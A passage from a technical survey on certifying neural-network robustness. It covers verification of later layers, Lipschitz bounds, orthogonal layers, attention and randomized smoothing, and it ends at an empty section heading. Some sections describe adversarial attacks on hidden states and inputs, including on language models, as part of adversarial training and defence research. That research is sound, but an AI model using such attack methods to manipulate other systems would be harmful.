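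Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, tried verifying only the last layers of an Audi network that uses camera images to compute where a car should drive next. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". If no feature vector at a chosen layer leads to a forbidden output, no image does, so they could ignore all earlier layers.

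But allowing every possible feature vector was too conservative, and bounds computed from all possible images also covered images that no camera would record. The researchers therefore measured the range of each feature over the training data and the differences between neighbouring features, and verified the last layers only within those limits. They could then prove the statement about steering far left, but not the stronger statement that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right.

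Both results assume that every image the car encounters produces features within the recorded limits, so a monitor has to check this while the car is driving. They also assume that a small additional network, trained to recognize bends from the same features, is always right. The method makes verification feasible by assuming a bound on the features, whereas the theorem in the previous section requires proving one.

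### The cost of a gradient attack

Gradient attacks also need less computation, though by a smaller factor. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the output and a backward pass to compute how the output depends on the perturbation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that each pass takes about 2NT arithmetic operations in a language model with N parameters and a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words). An attack with k steps on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, therefore takes about 4kNT operations.

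If we perturb a hidden layer instead, the backward pass can stop there. Let ρ be the fraction of layers after the cut. The cost falls to

$$2k(1+\rho)NT,$$

because each step still includes a full forward pass. We can save more by running the encoder once and storing its output, which doesn't change during the attack. The cost is then

$$2(1-\rho)NT + 4k\rho NT.$$

With eight steps and a cut halfway through the model, the three totals are 32NT, 24NT and 17NT. Even with a stored feature vector, the attack takes about half as much computation. The saving cannot exceed a factor of 1/ρ, and it is small for an early cut. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave correctly while an attack perturbs its hidden states. The saving still matters there because the attack runs at every training step. He and colleagues estimate that an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation.

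### Text is discrete

For text, checking features is easier mainly because the search is continuous rather than discrete. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to append 20 tokens to a prompt. A gradient gives a direction in which to move a token's vector, but the new vector usually doesn't match any token. Attacks on text therefore have to try many substitutions and run the model on each. Hidden states are lists of real numbers, so an attack can follow the gradient directly.

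He and colleagues compare the cost of three kinds of adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters:

| What the attack perturbs | Operations per training step (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 3,750 |
| Input embeddings | 184.5 |
| A hidden layer | 167.0 |

On two smaller models, token search takes about four to six times as much computation as the continuous methods. Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens achieves nearly all of that reduction. Moving to a hidden layer reduces computation by only another 9%, and the methods also differ in how they update the model. The discreteness of text is therefore a good reason to perturb continuous vectors, but it doesn't justify choosing a deep layer over the embeddings.

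The drawback is that most points in a ball of features don't correspond to any text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They verify classifiers that take a vector representing a whole sentence, and find that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences that the classifier might receive. They use boxes drawn around a sentence and several rewordings of it instead of balls. These boxes are easier to verify and contain more unseen rewordings.

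Verifying a region can also guarantee the wrong answer. One classifier, for example, has to recognize when users ask whether they are talking to a human. A language model reworded one such question to ask whether the listener enjoys conversation, which changed its meaning. If the encoder places the two questions close together, a proof that the answer is constant in a region containing both also proves that the classifier gets the second one wrong.

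### The feature vector may be longer than the input

Early convolutional layers usually expand the input, although later layers are often described as compressed versions of it. In VGG-16, the first convolutional layer turns 150,528 input numbers into 64 × 224 × 224 = 3,211,264, about 21 times as many. The network's convolutional layers are grouped into five blocks, each ending with a pooling step that halves the height and width. The feature vector becomes shorter than the input only after the fourth block.

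| Cut | Shape of the feature vector | Length | Relative to input | Layers left (ℓ) | (ℓ − 1)d, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the input | 3 × 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1 | 16 | 2.26 |
| After block 1 | 64 × 112 × 112 | 802,816 | 5.33 | 14 | 10.44 |
| After block 2 | 128 × 56 × 56 | 401,408 | 2.67 | 12 | 4.42 |
| After block 3 | 256 × 28 × 28 | 200,704 | 1.33 | 9 | 1.61 |
| After block 4 | 512 × 14 × 14 | 100,352 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.50 |
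| After block 5 | 512 × 7 × 7 | 25,088 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.05 |

The last column combines length and depth. A ReLU network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n units per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and one way to verify it is to check them all. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that this method has essentially the best possible worst-case running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time.

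For the head, d is the length of the feature vector. If we ignore the pooling steps, cutting after the first block makes the exponent more than four times as large, even though it removes two layers. The exponent falls below its original value only when the cut comes after the third block. All of these exponents are far too large for the method to be practical, and on a small ball the number of uncertain units better predicts the actual amount of computation. But the comparison shows that removing a few layers doesn't help in the worst case if the remaining layers start from a much longer vector.

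### Are features more robust than inputs?

In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023) claim that features are always more robust than inputs at the same level of "information distortion". They study split computing, in which a phone runs the encoder and sends the feature vector to a server that runs the head. An attacker who intercepts the transmission can change the feature vector directly, so robustness to feature changes matters for its own sake.

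Their proof uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much A tells us about B. Let X be the input, Y its label and T the feature vector. They define distortion as the information about the label that the encoder's input contains but the feature vector lacks, I(X; Y) − I(T; Y). Let X_adv be an altered input, T′ the feature vector computed from it, and T_adv a feature vector that an attacker has altered directly. Equal distortion means

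$$I(X_{adv}; Y) - I(T'; Y) = I(X; Y) - I(T_{adv}; Y).$$

Changing the input cannot add information about the label, so I(X_adv; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). It follows that I(T′; Y) ≤ I(T_adv; Y), so attacking the features leaves at least as much information about the label.

This comparison is unfair because the definition ignores the information an attacker removes from the input. Suppose the original input contains 3 bits of information about the label. An attack on the input removes one bit and the encoder loses another, leaving 1 bit. The distortion counts only the encoder's loss, so it is 1 bit. A direct attack on the features with the same distortion leaves 2 bits. It leaves more information only because the definition doesn't count the bit removed by the attack on the input.

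Mutual information is also a poor measure of robustness. An attack that makes a classifier call every cat a dog and every dog a cat preserves all the information about the label but reduces accuracy to zero.

The experiments compare the two spaces on a different basis, giving each attack the same budget per number, ε, in both. Zhang and colleagues ran ten attacks on six image classifiers: VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, each with and without an added layer that compresses the features. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifiers labelled correctly. On the compressed ResNet152 with ε = 0.01, the average success rate was 87.0% for attacks on the input and 29.5% for attacks on the features. The largest difference was for the Triangle attack, which succeeded 96.5% of the time on the input and 8.5% on the features. These differences, in percentage points, are the reductions of 57% and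 88% given in the paper's abstract.

The same ε is not comparable across the two spaces, however, because features have no natural unit. The gap in attack success between inputs and features also depends heavily on the compression layer and the attack. For two methods that shrink the data without such a layer, Triangle succeeded on at least 99.7% of images in both spaces at ε = 0.05. On the ordinary ResNet50 at ε = 0.003, a standard gradient attack succeeded on 92.9% of inputs and 62.9% of feature vectors, but a stronger attack with 100 steps reached 100% in both. Part of the apparent robustness was therefore due to weak attacks. For two adversarially trained networks, the gap persisted: the stronger attack succeeded on 97.4% of inputs and 28.3% of feature vectors in one, and 99.6% and 8.5% in the other.

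Even a real gap wouldn't make the network robust to input changes. The head receives only the feature vector, so every successful attack on the input also causes a successful feature perturbation. If an input change of size ε succeeds where no feature change of size ε does, the encoder must have turned it into a feature change larger than ε.

### What the split costs

The split moves part of the problem into bounding the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute exactly. Froese and colleagues prove that computing this constant for a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard in every p-norm, and that for three or more layers even approximating it is NP-hard. In practice, we don't need the exact value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound with little computation, though Brau and colleagues consider this bound overly pessimistic for ordinary networks. We therefore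 accept a weaker guarantee to make the computation feasible.

The feature adversary may also be stronger than any input adversary, since it can choose feature vectors that no input produces. In a language model, it could change the hidden state at every position independently, while a real attacker might only be able to add text at the end. He and colleagues reduce this mismatch by allowing perturbations only at the last few positions. Even so, training a network to resist the whole feature ball may waste effort on changes that never occur.

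| Task | What is cheap | What remains hard | What we have to assume or prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a linear head | An exact formula for the radius | Nothing in the head itself | A bound on the encoder |
| Verifying a ReLU head | No splitting on the encoder's units | Splitting on the head's uncertain units | The feature ball contains every feature vector that the input ball can produce |
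| Attacking features | A shorter backward pass, and one run of the encoder | Ruling out damage that the attack missed | The size limit matches the shifts that inputs can cause |
| Replacing text with hidden states | Gradient steps instead of token search | Knowing which vectors correspond to real text | The ball covers the text changes of interest |
| Bounding the encoder | Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants | A tight bound | The bound holds for every input in the ball |

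## Bounding how far an encoder can move its features

To convert a feature-space radius into an input-space radius, we need an upper bound on the feature shift. Any valid bound gives a valid certificate, but a bound that is ten times too large shrinks the certified input radius by the same factor. We can either compute a bound for an existing encoder or build an encoder whose bound we know in advance.

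### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest method bounds each layer separately. A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is W's largest singular value, and a ReLU never increases distances. If one function stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. So for an encoder with weight matrices W₁, …, W_n,

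$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\| \le \|W_n\| \cdots \|W_1\| \, \|\delta\|.$$

Qu and colleagues credit this bound to Szegedy and colleagues. Other components have similar rules. For example, Luo and colleagues prove a rule by which a residual block, which outputs x + g(x), has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of g.

The product grows exponentially with depth unless the norms are very close to 1. Fifty layers with norm 1.1 give a bound of 117, and fifty with norm 1.5 give about 640 million. The encoder's true Lipschitz constant may not grow at all. Consider a block that takes one number and computes its absolute value as

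$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The block's two weight matrices, (1, −1)ᵀ and (1, 1), each have norm √2, so the bound for the block is 2. Ten stacked blocks still compute |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a feature-space radius of 1, the certified input radius would be about 0.001 instead of 1. The bound is loose because it allows both ReLU units to be active at once, which never happens.

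### The steepest slope near the input

We can do better by looking only at inputs near x. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bound the slope of a classifier inside a ball around x instead of everywhere. Let c be the winning class and f_j the score of class j. In the L2 norm, their theorem guarantees that the answer is constant within

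$$\max_{R>0}\; \min\left\{ R,\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\| \le R} \|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_j(y)\|} \right\}.$$

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. The gap between the two scores changes by the integral of its slope along the line, so it cannot change by more than the length of the line times the steepest slope in the ball. The guaranteed radius can't exceed R because the slope bound holds only inside the ball. A larger R loosens this limit but may bring steeper regions into the ball. Suppose the score gap is 2 and the steepest slope within distance R of x is 1 + R. The guaranteed radius is then the smaller of R and 2/(1 + R), which is largest at R = 1, where both equal 1.

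A local bound matters because a good classifier should be almost flat within each class and change sharply between classes. As Hein and Andriushchenko point out, a global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. Their theorem also bounds the slope of the difference between two scores. If a perturbation raises both scores equally, the answer stays the same, but bounding each score separately would treat both changes as if they narrowed the gap between the scores.

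The same argument works for an encoder. The feature shift is at most ‖δ‖ times the largest value of ‖J(y)‖ in the ball, where J(y) is the matrix of slopes of all the features at y.

The remaining problem is to bound the largest slope without checking every point. For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko use a smooth version of ReLU whose slope rises with its input. Moving the network's input by a distance of up to R changes the input to a unit with weights u by at most R‖u‖, which gives the unit's lowest and highest possible slopes in the ball. They combine the worst values across all pairs of units. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The calculation takes much longer for deeper networks, because it has to follow almost every path through the network separately. Deleting inactive units, as Muthukumar and Sulam do, works at any depth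 but tightens the bound less.

### Interval propagation

Another approach computes the range of values each unit can take. It starts with the range of each input number, calculates the range of each unit in the first layer, and uses those ranges as the inputs to the next layer.

Take the input x = (2, 1) and let each number change by up to 1, so x₁ is between 1 and 3 and x₂ is between 0 and 2. The hidden layer has two neurons, and the encoder outputs their difference:

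$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h = a_1 - a_2.$$

At x, the feature h is 3 − 1 = 2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1, 5] and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 3]. After the ReLU, a₁ lies in [1, 5] and a₂ in [0, 3]. Therefore h is at least 1 − 3 = −2 and at most 5 − 0 = 5.

The true range is [0, 4]. A value of −2 would need both a₁ = 1, which requires x₁ = 1, and a₂ = 3, which requires x₁ = 3. Interval propagation still allows −2 because it tracks the range of each neuron but not how the neurons depend on each other.

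This loss can also grow exponentially with depth. The matrix

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

is its own inverse, so twenty linear layers that each multiply by W return the original input. But each layer makes the computed ranges √2 times wider, so after twenty layers they are 1,024 times too wide. The product of spectral norms is exactly 1 here. On the stacked absolute values, the situation is reversed. For inputs between 1 and 3, interval propagation finds that ReLU(−x) is always zero and gives the exact range at every depth. So neither method is always tighter than the other.

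### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method by Zhang and others that Qu and colleagues use, tracks how neurons depend on the input by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions instead of constants.

An active ReLU unit is already linear, and an inactive one is constant. If a unit's input z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies below the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1:

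$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so a₁ = x₁ + x₂. The input to the other neuron lies between −1 and 3, so with α = 1,

$$x_1 - x_2 \;\le\; a_2 \;\le\; 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.75.$$

Substituting these into h = a₁ − a₂ gives

$$0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.75 \;\le\; h \;\le\; 2x_2.$$

The left side is smallest at (1, 0), where it is −0.5, and the right side is at most 4. The substitution keeps x₁ and x₂ as variables until the end, so it never assigns two values to the same input. In a deeper network, we repeat the substitution layer by layer until only the input remains. The minimum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula. In the L2 norm, for instance, the minimum of a·(x + δ) over all δ of length at most r is a·x − r‖a‖.

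| Method | Range proved for the feature | Largest possible shift from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' L-infinity constants | −2 to 6 | 4 |
| Interval propagation | −2 to 5 | 4 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Steepest slope in the ball | 0 to 4 | 2 |
| Exact | 0 to 4 | 2 |

The slope bound is exact here because the network is tiny and equally steep whether or not the second neuron is active. For a deep encoder, we would also have to bound the slope, and that bound would usually be loose.

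### REaaS: converting radii for an encoder that clients cannot see

In REaaS, the cloud service that Qu and colleagues propose, the client certifies its own classifier and the service converts R_F into an input-space radius. The service finds that radius by binary search, using CROWN to bound the feature shift.

It starts with the range from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint, r = 5. For each of the d features, CROWN gives a lower bound L_i and an upper bound U_i on how much feature i can change when the input changes by up to r. The service combines them into

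$$R'_F = \sqrt{\max(L_1^2,\, U_1^2) + \cdots + \max(L_d^2,\, U_d^2)}.$$

When this bound is smaller than the client's radius R_F, the service accepts r and continues with the upper half of the range. Otherwise it continues with the lower half. It stops when the range is shorter than 0.001, after 14 rounds, and returns the lower end.

The result is sound because no feature can change by more than the larger of |L_i| and |U_i|, so the feature vector can't move farther than R'_F. The binary search returns only a radius that passed this test, or zero. If R'_F sometimes fell as r increased, the search could miss a larger valid radius, but it could not return an invalid one.

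R'_F can be loose even if CROWN's bound on every feature is exact, because it is calculated as if one input change could move all the features to their extremes at once. For a linear encoder with matrix W, the most that feature i can move is r‖w_i‖, where w_i is row i of W. R'_F is therefore r times the Frobenius norm of W (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), while the true largest shift is r times the spectral norm. If W has 256 perpendicular rows of length 1, R'_F is 16 times too large. The encoder in the experiments also has 256 features, so this looseness could matter in practice. Multiplying the spectral norms gives the exact largest shift in the linear case. Since both bounds are valid, a service could compute both and use the smaller one.

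An ordinary encoder can move its features so far that the converted radius is close to zero. Qu and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the pretraining loss:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \prod_{j=1}^{n} \|T_j\|,$$

where T₁, …, T_n are the encoder's linear layers and λ is 0.00075. They estimate the norms with the power method. An underestimate is harmless here because the certificates come from CROWN. A more serious concern is that the encoder could lower the penalty just by making all its features smaller. The pretraining method, MoCo, teaches the encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, and it can measure similarity by angle, which doesn't depend on length. But rescaling alone would not increase an input-space radius, and the measured radii did increase.

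The table shows average certified radii for encoders pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller, 200-category version of ImageNet, and tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. RoCL is a version of MoCo that uses adversarial training.

| Encoder and service | Client uses CROWN | Client uses randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| REaaS, ordinary MoCo encoder | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| REaaS, RoCL encoder | 0.015 | 0.014 |
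| REaaS, MoCo encoder with the spectral-norm penalty | 0.258 | 0.275 |
| Standard service, noise added to the image | Impossible | 0.226 |
| Full access to the encoder | 0.286 | 0.302 |

The penalty therefore increases the radius about 25-fold, from 0.011 to 0.275, and most of the benefit of REaaS depends on it. Without the penalty, certifying in feature space gives a radius about 20 times smaller than the 0.226 obtained by adding noise to the image with an ordinary MoCo encoder. RoCL's training against attacks made the encoder only slightly easier to certify.

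When the client uses CROWN, splitting the certificate in two makes its radii on three datasets only 10–12% smaller than with full access to the encoder. CROWN is also loose when applied to the whole network, so this small gap doesn't show that R'_F is nearly exact.

REaaS needs only two queries per test image, whereas randomized smoothing with the standard service needs one for each noisy copy of the image. The experiments in the table used 100,000 copies, so REaaS cut the number of queries 50,000-fold and reduced the server's running time from about 73 seconds per image to one. Clients of the standard service could use fewer copies, but using 1,000 lowers the average radius on SVHN from 0.226 to 0.186.

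These results come from a small encoder, with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, on 32 × 32-pixel images. The computation needed for each search round grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the largest layer's width, so the same procedure would take much more computation for a modern encoder.

### Encoders that cannot stretch distances

We can avoid most of this computation by building the encoder from layers that never increase distances. The product of their Lipschitz constants is then at most 1, so every feature-space radius is also a valid input-space radius.

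Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would guarantee this, but it only controls the largest singular value. If a layer has singular values 1 and 0.5, ten such layers can shrink some directions by a factor of 1,024. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies these methods to object detection, keeps all the singular values close to 1 because small ones also weaken the gradients that training relies on.

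A square matrix whose singular values are all exactly 1 is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I. Such a matrix preserves every distance:

$$\|Wx - Wy\|^2 = (x-y)^\top W^\top W (x-y) = \|x-y\|^2.$$

Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, since almost any small change to its entries breaks the condition. One solution is to train an unrestricted square matrix θ and compute W from it:

$$A = \theta - \theta^\top, \qquad W = \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac12 A^2 + \tfrac16 A^3 + \cdots$$

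The transpose of A is −A, so the transpose of W is exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A). Therefore WᵀW = I for every θ. For example,

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.765 & -0.644 \\ 0.644 & 0.765 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation by 0.7 radians. Training can change θ freely, and W will always be a rotation.

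The sum has infinitely many terms, so in practice we have to truncate it. If we stop after A²/2 in this example, the matrix stretches distances by about 3%. Over 32 such layers, the bound could be wrong by a factor of 2.5, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would be invalid. For a rotation of only 0.03 radians, the same approximation stretches distances by about one part in ten million.

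Brau and colleagues describe many alternatives. An early method, Parseval networks, penalizes the difference between WᵀW and I, but this only brings W close to orthogonal, so the layer's exact Lipschitz constant remains uncertain. For convolutions, one can apply the exponential or a similar formula to each spatial frequency separately, but every layer must then convert to frequencies and back.

The ReLU activation function never increases distances, but it can erase information because it maps every negative number to zero. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative, GroupSort, which divides the numbers into small groups and sorts each group. GroupSort never increases distances either, and because it only reorders the numbers, it preserves the vector's length and the lengths of the gradients that pass back through the layer.

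### What the constraint costs

An encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't enlarge small differences between inputs, but it can still classify well. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that if differently labelled inputs are always at least c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly, even after any perturbation smaller than c/2. Dividing the function by 2/c lowers its constant to 1 without changing its answers. The constraint therefore does not rule out robust classifiers that are much better than those available at the time. The paper attributes the shortfall to training, because the networks performed about equally poorly on training and test data, and larger ones were not much better.

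Part of the difficulty was the choice of activation function. If every weight matrix in a plain ReLU network has norm at most 1, the network can't compute |x|, even though |x| is 1-Lipschitz. In the construction above, both matrices have norm √2, and reducing them to norm 1 gives |x|/2. Brau and colleagues recount a proof by Anil and others that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function that outputs a single number, though the proof measures distance in the L-infinity norm. Murari and others recently showed that ReLU networks with residual connections can do this too. It is unknown whether either result extends to functions with several outputs, such as encoders.

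The training loss also matters. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained networks with different limits on the Lipschitz constant and found that a 1-Lipschitz network was much less accurate than a 32-Lipschitz one. They attribute this partly to reduced expressive power, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the two limits allow the same classifiers. Multiplying every score of a 1-Lipschitz classifier by 32 gives a 32-Lipschitz classifier with the same answers and certified radii. The difference comes from the loss, which rewards large gaps between scores. A 1-Lipschitz network can't produce large gaps between nearby inputs, so training still pushes for wider gaps even on images that the network already classifies correctly. A looser limit improves accuracy but usually leaves smaller certified radii.

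### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson try to make such networks much larger. Instead of computing each orthogonal matrix from a free matrix θ, they multiply the current matrix by a rotation at each training step. Large networks need low learning rates, so the rotations are small, and two or three terms of the exponential are usually enough to approximate them. Once per epoch, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

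The network must also combine information from different parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, possibly with its sign reversed. LipNeXt therefore uses no learned convolutions. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position, and rotates them back. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

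The activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. If it does this to half the channels, it can reproduce the effect of sorting pairs. For the pair (1, 3), a rotation gives (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1), which is the original pair in descending order.

The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier networks, BRONet and AOL, all trained without synthetic images. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The radii are in the L2 norm.

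| Data | Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | *LipNeXt* | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | *LipNeXt* | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | *LipNeXt* | 256 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
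| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | *LipNeXt* | 256 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt does better than the smaller one at the small radius but worse at the large radius. AOL beats both at the large radius, but its clean accuracy is considerably lower. To make still larger networks useful on this dataset, the researchers had to add synthetic images. With these images and 512 million parameters, certified accuracy at 36/255 rises to 81.7%.

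The largest LipNeXt on ImageNet has 2 billion parameters. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is 22.4%, well above the best earlier result in the comparison, 14.2%. At radius 36/255, it reaches 41.2%, slightly above the 40.7% of a BRONet with 86 million parameters, although BRONet, unlike LipNeXt, used synthetic images.

However, increasing the network's size does help, unlike in the 2018 paper. On 400 ImageNet categories, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers made no real difference.

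LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Brau and colleagues caution that this makes the validity of its Lipschitz constant depend on the precision of the whole pipeline.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a weight matrix. The layer computes a score for each pair of tokens from their inner product, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive averaging weights that add up to 1. Attention is hard to bound because the layer multiplies inputs by other inputs. Softmax does not cause the difficulty, since Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is only ½.

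We can see this with three tokens that are single numbers, q, T and −T, and with every weight matrix equal to 1. The scores for the first token are q², qT and −qT, so its output is

$$\frac{q\,e^{q^2} + T e^{qT} - T e^{-qT}}{e^{q^2} + e^{qT} + e^{-qT}}.$$

At q = 0, all the weights are ⅓ and the output is zero. The slope of the output with respect to q is (1 + 2T²)/3, which is 1 for T = 1, 67 for T = 10 and 6,667 for T = 100. T can be as large as we like, so no finite constant bounds the slope for all inputs. The slope grows with the square of T because a larger T makes the weights more sensitive to q and also puts the two outer tokens farther apart.

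The slope is finite if the tokens are bounded in size. Pixel values and word embeddings are bounded, and transformers usually also apply layer normalization, which rescales each token to roughly the same length before attention. But normalization can also amplify small changes without limit as the differences between a token's entries approach zero. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, but with a common value of 10⁻⁵, the amplification can still reach a factor of about 316.

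A finite bound can also be far too large to be useful. In the example, limiting tokens to between −10 and 10 still leaves a constant of at least 67 per layer. Multiplying this over twelve layers gives about 8 × 10²¹.

The layer can also compute its scores differently. Brau and colleagues describe a version by Kim and others that replaces the inner product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, the scores at q = 0 become 0, −T² and −T², so distant tokens receive almost no weight. The slope is 1.42 for T = 1 and almost exactly 1 for T = 10. However, many distant tokens can have a large combined effect. With a thousand tokens at 2.63 and another thousand at −2.63, the slope is about 9.5, so the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. LipsFormer, a vision transformer, uses cosine similarity for the scores, replaces layer normalization with simple centring, and reduces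 the weight of its residual branches.

These changes make a Lipschitz bound possible, but they have not produced large certified radii. In their 2026 review, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for stable training than for certification. For this reason, LipNeXt replaces attention with shifts, though it uses other ideas from transformers.

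For text, Abad Rocamora and others (2025) measure the distance between two texts by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. According to Brau and colleagues, they then bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to that distance, so one run of the network is enough to certify that its answer stays the same under a certain number of edits. No comparable bound is available for ordinary language models, which use dot-product attention. Even if someone proved that the later layers of such a model withstand every hidden-state change up to some size, we would not know which changes to the text cause hidden-state changes that small.

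## Certificates from Gaussian noise added at a hidden layer

An input certificate requires both a bound on the encoder and the feature-space radius R_F. This radius has an exact formula for a linear head but is hard to compute for a deep one. Randomized smoothing avoids this computation by adding Gaussian noise to the head's input many times and counting how often the head gives each answer. It works for a head of any size or architecture.

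### How randomized smoothing works

Researchers usually apply the method to a whole classifier f and an image x. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and run f on the result, many times over. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's answer is the same everywhere within an L2 distance of

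$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof is easiest with two classes. Suppose an attacker moves x by v. All we know about f is that it answers A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, so we have to consider the classifier for which moving x does the most damage. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test, shows that this classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to v. The image x lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from that boundary, and the attack brings it closer by ‖v‖. The probability of A becomes

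$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|v\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This equals R, because with two classes p_B is 1 − p_A.

The proof assumes nothing about f. The probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius than the formula gives, because f might be the worst-case linear classifier. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so a single run of f, with or without noise, can still be easy to fool.

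Large noise gives large radii only if f still classifies the noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images. On ImageNet, their classifier with σ = 0.25 has 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy falls to 44%, but certified accuracy at radius 3 is 12%.

### Why it takes so many samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by running 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on p_A. It uses 1 minus this bound as p_B. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure gives no certificate. The chance that it returns too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

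The number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same answer. When all n copies agree, the best lower bound on p_A at this confidence level is 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius to about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in computation raises the limit by only about half.

On a GPU of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. Classifying an image without certifying it takes far fewer noisy copies, and 100 copies of an ImageNet image took 0.15 seconds. Brau and colleagues contrast this repeated sampling with networks that have a known Lipschitz constant, which provide a deterministic certificate after a single run.

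### Moving the noise to a hidden layer

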